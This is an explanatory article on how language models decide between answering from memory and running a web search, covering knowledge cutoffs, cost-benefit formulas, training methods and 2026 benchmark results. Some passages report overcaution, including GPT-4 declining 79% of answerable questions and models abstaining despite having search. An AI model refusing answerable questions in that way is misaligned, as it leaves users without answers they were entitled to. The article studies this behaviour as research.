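# Training models to recognise their knowledge limits versus prompting them to retrieve

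## The choice between memory and search

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece, or token, at a time. It works from billions of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training the program on a very large body of writing. The weights hold a good deal of information about the world, so a model can answer many questions without looking anything up. Papers call this information parametric knowledge; a plainer word is memory. Most chat assistants built on such models can also search the web, and increasingly do. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gathered the chat histories of 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek and found that the share of answers that used web search was rising on all four.

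For each question, an assistant either answers from memory or looks things up. Developers can influence that choice by writing rules into the text the model reads before each conversation, or by training the model to make the choice without such rules.

### The knowledge cutoff, the search call and the system prompt

A model's memory holds little or nothing from after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), the published instructions for one of the company's Claude models, gives the end of June 2026 as the date past which the model "can't answer reliably". The instructions also supply the current date, without which the model could not calculate how old its memory is. In practice, the cutoff is less sharp than a single date suggests. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites Llama 2, which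 had training data up to 2022 but tended to answer with facts from earlier years such as 2019.

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web search tool* shows how a search works, using a question about the birth of the mathematician Claude Shannon. The model receives the question along with a description of the tool, then either starts an answer or writes a request to search. In the example, it requests a search for "claude shannon birth date". Anthropic's servers, not the model, run the query and add the results, here a Wikipedia page, to the model's input. The model reads them and either searches again or writes an answer with a citation. In this case, it answers that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan.

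The example is odd because the same page lists established facts among the things Claude answers without searching, and the birth date of a famous man who died in 2001 is well established. The search takes time and costs money ($10 per 1,000 searches, plus the tokens the results take up), and the model could probably have recalled the date without it.

A system prompt is a set of instructions that comes before the conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps use one at the start of every conversation to provide up-to-date information and encourage certain behaviour. Developers can tell the model when to search and when not to, either in the system prompt or in the description of the search tool. Outsiders can rarely read these instructions. Anthropic publishes the system prompt for some chats with web search turned off, but not those for chats with search turned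 on. To study OpenAI's search instructions, Amani and colleagues had to use copies that other people had reverse-engineered.

### Four outcomes

Whether a question calls for a search depends on the model as much as on the question. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, turn this into a measurement. They put the same question to the same model once with no tool and once with the tool compulsory, and score both answers between 0 and 1. The model needs the tool if its unaided score falls below an acceptable level. The utility of the tool is the difference between the two scores:

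utility = score with the tool − score without the tool

A model that already earns full marks unaided cannot gain from searching, so utility cannot exceed one minus the unaided score. Need depends only on the model and the question, but utility also depends on the search engine and what it returns, so a developer must know more to estimate utility.

Crossing need with the decision gives four outcomes.

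| | The model searches | The model does not search |
|---|---|---|
| It needs a search | Right choice. A user asks when the local pharmacy closes today, and the model looks up the hours. | Under-searching. A user asks what a train ticket costs, and the model quotes a fare from two years ago. |
| It needs no search | Over-searching. A user asks how many days a leap year has, and the model consults three websites. | Right choice. A user asks for a rhyme for "orange juice", and the model tries one at once. |

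In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) compare two questions. The first asks for the name of the treaty that governs international sales of conventional weapons. The second asks which precious metal lost 3,900 rupees per 10 grams on the New Delhi market on 18 November 2025. Any capable model should be able to answer the first from memory. The answer to the second comes from one day's market report, published, as far as they could establish, after the training of the models they tested had ended. They call an assistant that searches for both answers an over-searcher and one that searches for neither an under-searcher.

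Under-searching can lead a model to give a fluent but wrong answer. It can also lead to abstention, where the model declines to answer even though it has a working search tool. Abstention doesn't mislead the user, but someone who asks for the price of gold still doesn't get it.

Over-searching is often merely wasteful, but it can also spoil a good answer, because search results contain errors and irrelevant material that the model may use. Wu and colleagues found that when GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had to search, 48 of the 150 answers that had scored high on factuality without search got worse. Across all 500 test items, though, search usually changed little, with 290 staying in the same quality band.

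### Three ways to lack an answer

A model may never have learned a fact, or it may have learned a value that has since changed. It may also be that nobody knows the answer, in which case neither training nor searching will produce it.

The survey on knowledge boundaries precisely defines two of these types of unknown. Let *Q* be the set of all questions that test a piece of knowledge *k*, each with its correct answer. If the model gives the correct answer a probability below some threshold ε for every question in *Q*, then *k* is a model-specific unknown, which is knowledge that people have but this model lacks. If *Q* is empty because no human could supply a correct answer, then *k* is a model-agnostic unknown, such as next week's lottery numbers.

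The survey counts outdated facts as one source of model-specific unknowns, which fits its definition, but they should be considered separately when deciding whether to search. A model that never saw a fact in training will often give different answers on different tries, and this inconsistency is a usable warning. But a model that learned a minister's name thoroughly may keep giving it with high confidence long after the minister has resigned. Checking the model's consistency or confidence helps little in this case, because the model would have to take into account that ministers change and that time has passed.

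The best response to a question nobody can answer is to say so, but searching can make models less likely to do that. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search raised accuracy on answerable questions but made models worse at abstaining from unanswerable ones. It also reports that abstention improved considerably when the search results contained negative evidence.

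Sometimes a model holds a fact but produces it only for certain wordings of the question, which the survey calls prompt-sensitive knowledge. A tester who tries only one wording can mistake this for a gap in memory and conclude that the model needs to search, when rephrasing the question would have been enough.

### The two routes

Prompting is quicker than training. Pathirage and Srijomkwan used a typical one-sentence rule that reserves web search for requests about "current, real-time information" and for "obscure facts you do not know". A model can often recognise the first kind of request from a temporal cue, such as "latest", "current" or a year. To follow the second part of the rule, the model must already be able to tell which obscure facts it does not know, and rewording the rule cannot give it that ability.

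Prompt rules still have practical advantages. A developer can rewrite one in a minute without access to the model's weights, and can include information that training could not have anticipated, such as today's date or that the assistant serves a pharmacy.

Training takes longer than prompting and changes the model's weights. In the simpler form, imitation, developers label each question in a collection "search" or "answer directly" and adjust the weights until the model reproduces the labels. The labels reflect this model's limits if developers choose "search" for questions it kept getting wrong, but they reflect someone's opinion if developers rely on a person's judgement of which questions look difficult. In the other form, reinforcement learning, nobody labels the decisions. The model makes many attempts, some with searches and some without, a program scores the results, and training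 makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Often the score depends only on whether the final answer is right, which is called an outcome reward.

Real assistants combine training and prompting. Anthropic's documentation describes a default tendency to search for current or changing information and says this triggering is "steerable through your system prompt". Amani and colleagues tested this mix by giving one OpenAI model the search instructions written for another. The swap changed how often some models searched, but the differences between the models mostly remained. In one intermediate design, Wu and colleagues left their models' weights unchanged and trained a small separate classifier to predict whether the model needed a tool. The classifier used the hidden state, the numbers that a model computes internally while reading a question.

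### Where the two routes came from

The training route began with work that did not involve search tools. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) wanted to make models honest, and reasoned that a model must recognise what it does not know before it can admit it. They had a model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training set. The model learned from these labels to estimate, before answering, the probability that it knew the answer.

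Models trained to estimate their chance of knowing an answer did this well on new trivia questions. The largest, with 52 billion weights, had a 0.86 chance of ranking a question it could answer above one it could not, where 0.5 is guessing. It scored only 0.61 on a story-completion task absent from its training, and its probabilities on unfamiliar tasks were often badly calibrated, meaning they did not match how often it was right. Its estimates did respond sensibly to documents. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model put its chance of knowing at 18%, which rose to 78% when it was given a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

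Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with different training data to test whether a model had learned about itself or only which questions are hard for everyone. The first model gave an average probability of 0.46 that it knew the answer to questions only it could answer, and 0.41 for questions only the second could answer. The second model showed the reverse pattern. The score therefore reflected some self-knowledge, but not much. Researchers soon used such signals to trigger retrieval, the fetching of documents for a model to read.

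*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) qualified many researchers' expectation that larger models would remember more and more facts. A team from the University of Washington, Johns Hopkins University and the Allen Institute for AI wrote 14,000 questions about people, places and works, and measured each subject's fame by its Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 questions about the most obscure subjects, GPT-3 answered 19% correctly, barely better than far smaller models. Across all the questions, retrieval corrected GPT-3's wrong answers to 17% but made its right answers wrong on another 10%, mostly where the retrieved passage lacked the answer. The team therefore used retrieval only when a subject's fame fell below a threshold, which they tuned separately for each type of question. Their best version answered 46.5% correctly, 5.3 points more than any method without the threshold, and the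 approach cut the cost of using GPT-3 by up to half. Later methods used signals from the model instead of the subject's fame, which can't show that the model's knowledge is out of date, as when a very famous office changes hands.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, introduced FLARE, a method that uses the probabilities a model assigns to its own words to decide when to search. The model drafts its next sentence and keeps it if every token's probability is above a threshold. If any token falls below, the draft becomes a search query, and the model rewrites the sentence using the retrieved documents. The method requires no training. It relies on the belief, common at the time, that a low probability usually indicates missing knowledge. Jiang and colleagues also tried prompting the model to ask for searches, using written instructions and worked examples,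 but found that the resulting queries might not be reliable.

Five months later, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, trained a model to decide for itself when to fetch documents and to signal this by emitting a special marker. They asked GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, to judge for thousands of requests whether outside documents would help to produce a better response. They trained a smaller model to copy those judgements, used it to insert markers throughout a large set of example texts, and trained the final model on the result. It beat ChatGPT on several tasks, and a developer could still make it retrieve more or less often by adjusting a threshold. Asai and colleagues assumed that a stronger model could teach a weaker one when to look things up. But GPT-4 judged the request, and the labels did not depend on whether the weaker model already knew the answer. Much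 of the later work used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own successes and failures.

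## Theory: when a search is worth its cost

A search is worth making when it raises the chance of a right answer by enough to cover its cost. Suppose a right answer is worth v to the user and a wrong one does damage w. Let p_m be the chance that an answer from memory is right, p_s the chance that an answer is right after a search, and c the cost of searching, which includes the wait as well as the bill. On average, the two actions are worth:

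answer from memory: p_m × v − (1 − p_m) × w

search, then answer: p_s × v − (1 − p_s) × w − c

Subtracting the upper line from the lower gives the decision rule. The model should search when

(p_s − p_m)(v + w) > c

The improvement is multiplied by v + w because a search that replaces a wrong answer with a right one gains v and avoids w.

With v at 20 cents, w at 60 cents and c at 4 cents (roughly the cost of one search on a mid-priced model in late 2026), a search is worth its cost if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 4/80, or 5 percentage points. If a wrong answer would do $100 of damage, as a wrong drug dose might, an improvement of 0.04 percentage points is enough. The same model should therefore search more often for a pharmacy than for a pub quiz, so the stakes are also worth stating in the system prompt.

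If search results tend to mislead the model, p_s can fall below p_m, and then even a free search does harm.

### Abstention as a third action

An assistant can also abstain, which has a value of zero because it brings no benefit and does no harm. Answering from memory is better than abstaining when p_m exceeds w/(v + w), and searching is better than abstaining when p_s exceeds (w + c)/(v + w). With the amounts above, these thresholds are 0.75 and 0.80.

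A model with a 70% chance of being right should therefore not answer from memory. If a search would raise that chance to 95%, searching is worth 12 cents on average and is the best choice. If the web has nothing useful on the subject and the chance stays at 70%, searching loses 8 cents on average, and the model should abstain.

The model can also abstain after searching, which makes some searches worthwhile that would otherwise lose money. Suppose a search has an even chance of finding a clear page, after which the model is right 98% of the time. Otherwise it finds no answer, and a guess is right 10% of the time. A model that always answers loses about 21 cents per question, while one that abstains when the search fails gains about 5 cents. This gain depends on the model recognising when the results lack an answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* found that search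 made models worse at abstaining, so in practice they may lose much of the gain.

### Need, utility and affordability

Wu and colleagues add affordability to need and utility. A call is affordable if its gain justifies its cost. In the rule, need depends only on p_m, and utility is the actual value of p_s − p_m on a particular question.

Wu and colleagues use these definitions to build an ideal policy. If calls cost nothing, it calls whenever utility is positive. If calls have a cost, it calls only when the expected utility exceeds that cost. Under a budget of K calls, it calls on the K questions with the largest positive utilities. For example, with two calls and five questions whose utilities are 0, 0.1, 0.9, −0.3 and 0.6, it uses the calls on the third and fifth questions. A model that meets the questions in order may use both calls before it reaches those. Wu and colleagues score a model's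 own use of a budget by keeping only the first K calls it chooses to make. The ideal policy requires knowing in advance how each question would turn out with and without a call, so they treat it as an upper bound that no real assistant could reach.

They also separate true need and utility from what the model perceives. To measure perceived need, they ask the model whether it can answer alone, without mentioning any tool. To measure perceived utility, they offer the tool and see whether the model calls it. The perceived values often differed from the true ones.

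*From Knowing to Acting* (2026), a benchmark for models that use tools, cites a theoretical argument that a model should use tools exactly when a question falls outside its knowledge. This rule considers only need, which works well when searches succeed at about the same rate for every question. If p_s is always 0.95, for example, the model in the example above should search whenever p_m is below 0.90. The rule works badly when need is high but a search has no utility, as with a question about next week's lottery numbers.

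### Labelling need by counting right answers

Researchers cannot observe p_m directly, so they estimate it from the model's repeated attempts at a question without search, as Kadavath and colleagues did. The solve rate is the share of attempts the model gets right, so six correct attempts out of eight give a solve rate of 0.75.

*SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a method for training search agents. It runs one group of attempts at each question without search and another with it. A question is labelled "no search" if the number of right answers without search reaches a threshold, and "need search" if the model never succeeds without search but succeeds at least once with it. All other questions stay undetermined, including those the model never answers correctly, and the training neither rewards nor penalises searching on them.

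With few attempts, a question the model can sometimes answer can easily look like one it can never answer. A model that would be right 30% of the time has a 24% chance of failing four attempts in a row, but only a 6% chance of failing eight. A single attempt takes less compute but is a cruder test. Wu and colleagues give their open models one attempt with random variation turned off, and on open-ended questions they count a factuality score below 0.9 as a need to search.

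*Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) turns the same comparison into examples for the model to imitate. The example is a correct attempt with the fewest calls if the model succeeds only with tools, and a correct attempt with no calls if it can succeed without them. The second case includes questions that the model gets right alone but wrong with tools, so the training also discourages harmful searches.

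Labels made this way apply to only one model. Another model may have been trained on more text about the subject, or may be large enough to retain more of its training text, so its solve rate on the same question will differ. Borrowed labels, such as those that Asai and colleagues took from GPT-4, can therefore teach a model to search when it could have answered correctly without searching, or to guess when it should have searched.

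Even for a single model, labels for which questions need search become outdated during training. As Tang and colleagues trained their model, the share of questions it could answer without search rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Their method therefore keeps running new attempts and updating the labels.

### Facts that go out of date

A solve rate also has a date, because it depends on which answer was correct when someone did the counting. To allow for this, split p_m into two parts:

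p_m = chance that the remembered value was right at the cutoff × chance that it has not changed since

If a change is equally likely at any moment and comes every T years on average, the chance of no change in m years is e^(−m/T). If an office changes hands about every four years, the chance that it has the same holder one year after the cutoff is e^(−1/4), or about 0.78. A model that had a 98% chance of naming the holder correctly at the cutoff now has a chance of 0.98 × 0.78, or about 0.76.

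The table applies the rule to three examples, with the same v, w and c as before. All the probabilities except 0.78 are invented.

| Illustration | Right at cutoff | Unchanged since | p_m | p_s | Value of memory | Value of search | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country's capital city | 0.99 | about 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 19 cents | 15 cents | Answer from memory |
| An office that changes hands about every four years, one year after the cutoff | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 1 cent | 12 cents | Search |
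| Today's price of gold | 0.98 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.90 | −60 cents | 8 cents | Search |

Without a search tool, the model should abstain on the question about the price of gold. It should answer the question about the office, though answering is only slightly better than abstaining, and ideally it should warn that its information may be out of date.

A well-calibrated model can still make this error. Suppose 98% of the answers it gives with 98% confidence agree with its training data. A year later its weights are the same, so it gives the same answers with the same confidence, but only 76% of those about offices of this kind are still right. It is now overconfident on them by 22 percentage points. More training on data from the same period would not reveal the problem, because the old answers are still correct in that data.

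Zhang and Choi measured this effect in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023). They tested question-answering systems trained on answers from 2018 on 322 questions, using the correct answers for 2021, 157 of which had changed. The accuracy of a system that answered from memory fell from 36% to 17%. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.13 to 0.26.

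They then trained a separate small model to predict how long a fact will last, using dated facts from Wikidata, a public database. Multiplying the system's confidence by the predicted chance that the fact had lasted three years brought the calibration error back to 0.13. Lowering confidence by the same amount for every question brought it only to 0.18, so knowing which facts were likely to change helped. Treating nearly every fact as stale also works poorly. When they gave GPT-4 the same questions, it declined to answer 79% of those whose answers had not changed.

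Zhang and Choi also used the prediction to decide when to retrieve, fetching an updated Wikipedia passage if a change was at least 50% likely. This method answered 20.5% of questions correctly while retrieving for 46% of them, compared with 19.6% when retrieving for all of them. The difference in accuracy is only about three questions, but the method avoided more than half the retrievals.

When mistakes are serious, a 50% threshold makes the model search far too late. In the office example, the model should search once p_m drops below 0.90, which happens about four months after the cutoff, when the chance of a change is only 8%. With a 50% threshold, it would keep answering from memory for almost three years.

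The formula ignores how long a fact has already been true, a limitation that Zhang and Choi acknowledge in their own system. Many offices have fixed terms, and a four-year term that began three and a half years before the cutoff will certainly have ended by a year after it, but the formula still gives a 0.78 chance that it hasn't. The official cutoff can also mislead. If a model's answers mostly reflect the world three years before that date, as Llama 2's tended to, the chance of naming the right office-holder falls from 0.76 to 0.36.

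Models seem to hold some of the information this calculation requires. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) consistently found differences in confidence and internal representations between changeable and unchangeable facts in six language models. Training could build on those differences to teach a model which facts go stale quickly. The model still has to work out the time since its cutoff from the date in its prompt.

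### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models set w, the damage from a wrong answer in the decision rule, to zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A right answer earns v = 1 and a wrong one loses w = 0, so the threshold for answering, w/(v + w), is zero. Any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining, so developers who tune a model to score well on such tests teach it to guess.

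Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to announce the penalty in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer with chance p of being right then has an expected score of

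p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p exceeds t. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. Such a penalty also strengthens the case for searching. It raises v + w from 1 point to 10, so the same improvement in accuracy is worth ten times as much.

Kalai and colleagues trace other errors to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. They also argue that pretraining tends to produce good calibration, because a model whose probabilities were consistently too high or too low could reduce its training error by rescaling them. Later training can undo this. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before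 reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. A developer who wants a model to search according to its own confidence therefore has to check that the model is still well calibrated after later training.

### Why free searches lead to constant searching

An outcome reward also sets w to zero, and if searches are free to the model, c is zero too. Suppose the model searches with probability s on some question, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. Its expected reward is

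p_m + s × (p_s − p_m)

If a search helps at all, the reward grows with s, so training pushes s towards 1. The push is weaker when the improvement is small, but nothing in the reward counteracts it.

Where the model already knows the answer and a search would do no harm, p_s equals p_m, so the reward is the same whether or not the model searches. The model learns to search on these questions because, early in training, it cannot tell what it knows and treats every question the same way, and on a set of hard questions searching helps on average. Answering from memory earns more reward only on questions where searching does harm, and the model benefits from this only if it can recognise those questions.

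Tang and colleagues observed this drift in a model trained with an outcome reward. The share of attempts without any search fell almost to zero within 50 steps, and eventually about half of the model's searches came after it already had enough evidence. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested the cause in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* by changing the reward so that it no longer depended on correctness alone. Unnecessary tool calls fell by 66.7% in a model with 7 billion weights and by 60.7% in one with 32 billion, with no loss of accuracy.

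Subtracting a fixed penalty for each search puts c back into the reward. When Tang and colleagues tried this, the model stopped making searches it needed, accuracy fell below that of the plain outcome reward, and training collapsed at around step 250. They warn that a model may learn to avoid searching before it has learned to search well. At that stage p_s − p_m is still small, so even a modest penalty can outweigh it. Their own method starts penalising searches only once accuracy stops improving. It penalises every search on "no search" questions, but on "need search" questions it penalises only searches beyond the smallest number that produced a right answer.

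### What a search costs

For a developer, c includes the vendor's fee. OpenAI charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, according to its price list, *Flagship models*, and Anthropic charges the same. Google gives developers 5,000 free searches a month and then charges $14 per 1,000. It charges for each query, so a question that takes three queries costs three times as much as one that takes a single query.

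The developer also pays for the text a search returns, which the model reads as input. The amount of text varies, but OpenAI bills a fixed 8,000 tokens per search for two older models. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens, so 8,000 tokens is roughly three pages. At the $8 per million input tokens listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, those 8,000 tokens cost 6.4 cents, and the whole search costs 7.4 cents.

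Prompting adds a cost to every request, because the model reads the search rule whether or not it searches. A detailed rule of 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, adds $16 to the cost of 1,000 questions on Claude Fable 5.2. Vendors charge much less for cached input, which is text they have recently processed and stored. At the cached price of $0.20 per million tokens, the same rule adds $0.40.

The table gives these costs for 1,000 questions when the model searches for 20%, 50% or all of them. It assumes one search of 8,000 tokens per searched question and leaves out the cost of the question and the written answer. The Google figures do not account for the free allowance and use token prices that will double in January 2027.

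| Model | 20% searched | 50% searched | 100% searched | 2,000-token rule, full price | 2,000-token rule, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $18.00 | $45.00 | $90.00 | $20.00 | $2.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $14.80 | $37.00 | $74.00 | $16.00 | $0.40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $8.40 | $21.00 | $42.00 | $8.00 | $0.40 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $5.20 | $13.00 | $26.00 | $4.00 | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $4.00 | $10.00 | $20.00 | $1.50 | $0.15 |
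| GPT-6 Luna | $2.16 | $5.40 | $10.80 | $0.20 | $0.02 |

On the expensive models, most of the cost comes from reading search results, so shortening the results saves almost as much as searching less often. On GPT-6 Luna, the search fee makes up over 90% of the cost, so the only way to save much is to search less often.

Search results also stay in the conversation, and Anthropic counts them as input again on every later turn. Over ten more turns on Claude Fable 5.2, the 8,000 tokens would add 1.6 cents if read from the cache or 64 cents at full price. An unnecessary search early in a long conversation can cost several times its original price.

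With caching, the length of a search rule is a weak argument against prompting. On Claude Fable 5.2, a cached rule pays for itself if it prevents six needless searches in 1,000 questions, compared with 217 for an uncached rule. Caching suits busy services, since Anthropic's cheaper caching option stores text for only five minutes and charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store it. A pharmacy's assistant that gets one question an hour would save nothing with that option.

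Training a model to decide when to search adds no text to each request, but someone has to pay for the training once, and the developer needs access to the model's weights or to a vendor's training service. OpenAI has closed its training service to new users, so newcomers who build on its models can use only prompts and controls outside the model.

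## Experiments on what models need, sense and do when search is optional

In 2026, several groups tested how well models decide when to use a tool by giving them a search engine or a calculator and making its use optional. A developer would want to know this before training a model to search at the right times or writing rules for when it should. Some groups also examined the models' hidden states, because these may contain a usable signal that the model lacks an answer even when it doesn't search.

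### Free choice compared with always and never searching

Wu and colleagues asked seven models to write a paragraph about each of 500 names and terms from real ChatGPT conversations. These ranged from the familiar, such as the National Guards, to the obscure, such as CDA01, a part number for an electrical component. Almost half had no Wikipedia page. Each model did the task without search, with compulsory search, and with optional search. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, split every answer into separate claims and checked them on the web. The score is the share of claims that were correct.

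| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Chooses for itself (share searched) | Same share, picked at random | Hindsight optimum (share searched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.66 | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.76 | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.81 | 0.87 (60%) |
| Llama3.2-3B-IT | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.70 | 0.83 (57%) |
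| Mistral3.1-24B-IT | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.70 | 0.88 (51%) |
| Gemma3-27B-IT | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.78 | 0.85 (59%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.85 | 0.94 (39%) |

The random column is calculated from the other figures. It gives a model's expected score if it searched equally often but the questions it searched on were chosen at random.

Llama always searched and Mistral never did, so neither was selective about when to search. GPT-OSS-120B chose quite well when to search, gaining 0.11 of the 0.15 points that search could add while searching for only 30% of the questions. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, did no better than choosing at random. It had little to gain on average, because compulsory search raised its score by only 0.01.

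The hindsight optimum is Wu and colleagues' ideal policy with free searches, so it takes the better of the first two answers to each question. This inflates its score, because some of the difference between two answers is luck. Suppose search makes no difference and every answer scores 0.8 or 0.9 with equal chance. The average is 0.85 with or without search, but the better of two answers averages 0.875. GPT-5.5 ran with random variation on, so its 0.94 overstates how much better choices could achieve. The open models ran with it off, but their scores still depended on single answers and on GPT-4o's judgement. Repeating each condition several times would have separated luck from real benefit.

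GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B made better decisions about when to search on two other question sets. On 314 short factual questions, such as which country produces Da Hong Pao tea, GPT-5.5 scored 0.65 without search, 0.57 with compulsory search and 0.66 when it chose for itself. Searching on the same share of questions, picked at random, would have given about 0.61. On 500 questions that users had put to ChatGPT, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.53 without search, 0.45 with compulsory search and 0.57 when it chose, compared with 0.50 for random choice. Both models therefore avoided many of the searches that would have lowered their scores.

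A harmful search often leads the model to answer a less likely meaning of the question instead of the obvious one. When asked about "Sky Blue", GPT-OSS-120B described the colour from memory and got every claim right. With search, it found results about Coventry City, an English football club with that nickname, and an American women's team, so it wrote about the clubs and scored 0.58.

Even the models that were better at choosing when to search often didn't search when it would have helped. When Wu and colleagues repeated the first test with Perplexity's search engine, searching improved GPT-OSS-120B's answer on 173 of the 500 items, but the model chose to search on 79 of those (46%). It also searched on 65 of the 327 items where searching didn't improve its answer.

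### What models report and what their hidden states reveal

To find out whether a model needs help, Wu and colleagues asked it in three ways. They asked for a yes-or-no field in a structured reply, asked "Do you know the answer to the question?", and asked whether the model needed help. The wording noticeably changed the answers. GPT-OSS-120B judged its need fairly well but was worse at choosing its searches. GPT-5.5 made mistakes in both directions, and sometimes searched after reporting that it needed no help.

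On questions left out of their training, the small classifiers that Wu and colleagues trained on the hidden states of the six open models usually predicted need more accurately than the models' own statements did. The improvement was largest for the smaller models. (OpenAI does not give outsiders access to GPT-5.5's hidden states.)

The classifiers' predictions were still far from perfect. The table shows how often they ranked a question that needs a search above one that does not, averaged over the six models. The last two columns give the same measure for classifiers that Wu and colleagues trained to predict whether a search would improve the answer.

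| Questions | Predicting need | Predicting benefit | Predicting benefit, with the tool's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and terms | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Users' questions | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Short factual questions | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the short factual questions, the need score was 0.88 for Qwen3-30B-IT but 0.50 for Gemma, which is no better than guessing.

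Benefit is harder to predict than need because the hidden state is taken before the search, so it can hold little information about what the search engine will return or how well the model will use it. Adding the tool's description did not help much, since knowing that a tool searches the web is not enough to predict that "Sky Blue" will bring up football clubs. Benefit is also the difference between two noisy scores, while need depends on only one.

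Wu and colleagues also used the need predictor to decide when to search. On the names and terms, GPT-OSS-120B's score rose from 0.72 to 0.76, but the share of questions it searched rose from 30% to 72%. Mistral's score rose from 0.70 to 0.79 because it searched for 73% of the items. Searching for the same number of items chosen at random would have worked equally well, so Mistral gained from searching more, not from choosing well. The method worked better for Qwen3-30B-IT, whose share of searches fell from 95% to 68% while its score fell by only 0.01.

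On users' questions, the predictor lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.57 to 0.50. Requiring search had already made the model worse on these questions, so making it search when its memory was weak often replaced a poor answer with a worse one. A developer using such a predictor should first check that searching helps on the questions it flags.

The predictor did better under a limit on the number of searches. With 40% allowed, Qwen3-30B-IT scored 0.78 on the names and terms using the predictor and 0.74 on its own. But the comparison favours the predictor. It ranked all 500 items in advance, which no real assistant could do, while the model's own searches counted only until the allowance ran out.

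### Telling the model what a search costs

Wu and colleagues also gave the models the information they needed to ration searches themselves. They gave each model an imaginary $10,000 for 500 questions and varied the price of a search. One version of the prompt stated how many searches the model could still afford. The other gave only the price, the budget and the number of searches so far, so the model had to work out how many searches it had left.

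Most models searched less as the price rose, but they still overspent. The budget covered 200 searches at $50 each, and Gemma and Qwen3-30B-IT often exceeded their limits even at prices above $50. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to its budget. None of the models controlled their spending when they had to calculate their remaining budget themselves.

Mentioning cost in the prompt also did not lead the models to save their searches for the questions where searching would help most. Most models gained slightly more from search when the prompt did not mention cost, and for Llama and Mistral the difference was much larger. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore enforce it in software outside the model.

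### Where the mismatch between need and action arises

A model may search at the wrong times because its hidden state holds no good signal of whether it needs to search, or because it holds one that has too little influence on the decision. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish these causes in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models had a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions.

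Cheng and colleagues first had each model attempt every question ten times without a tool. They counted the tool as necessary if the model failed at least once. They then offered the tool and recorded whether the model used it. The model's choice did not match the measured need in 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic cases and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual cases.

Whether a model used tools too much or too little depended on the model and the task. On the arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B used the calculator needlessly on 38.2% and failed to use it when necessary on only 3.5%. Llama-3.2-3B failed to use it when necessary on 39.0% and used it needlessly on 15.0%. On the factual questions, however, Qwen3-8B searched too little more often than too much. A single instruction to use tools more, or less, would therefore help in some of these cases and do harm in others.

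#### How strict the label is

The label marks the tool as necessary if the model fails even once in ten attempts, which is a strict test. A model that gets a question right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once, so the label often applies when answering from memory would be reasonable. The average share of factual questions marked as needing a search was 22.5% with five attempts, 28.2% with ten and 31.4% with fifteen.

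The strict standard inflates the count of missed searches much more than the count of needless ones, because a model rarely needs a tool for a question it answers correctly ten times out of ten. The evidence for Qwen3-8B's overuse of the calculator is therefore stronger than the evidence for Llama-3.2-3B's underuse.

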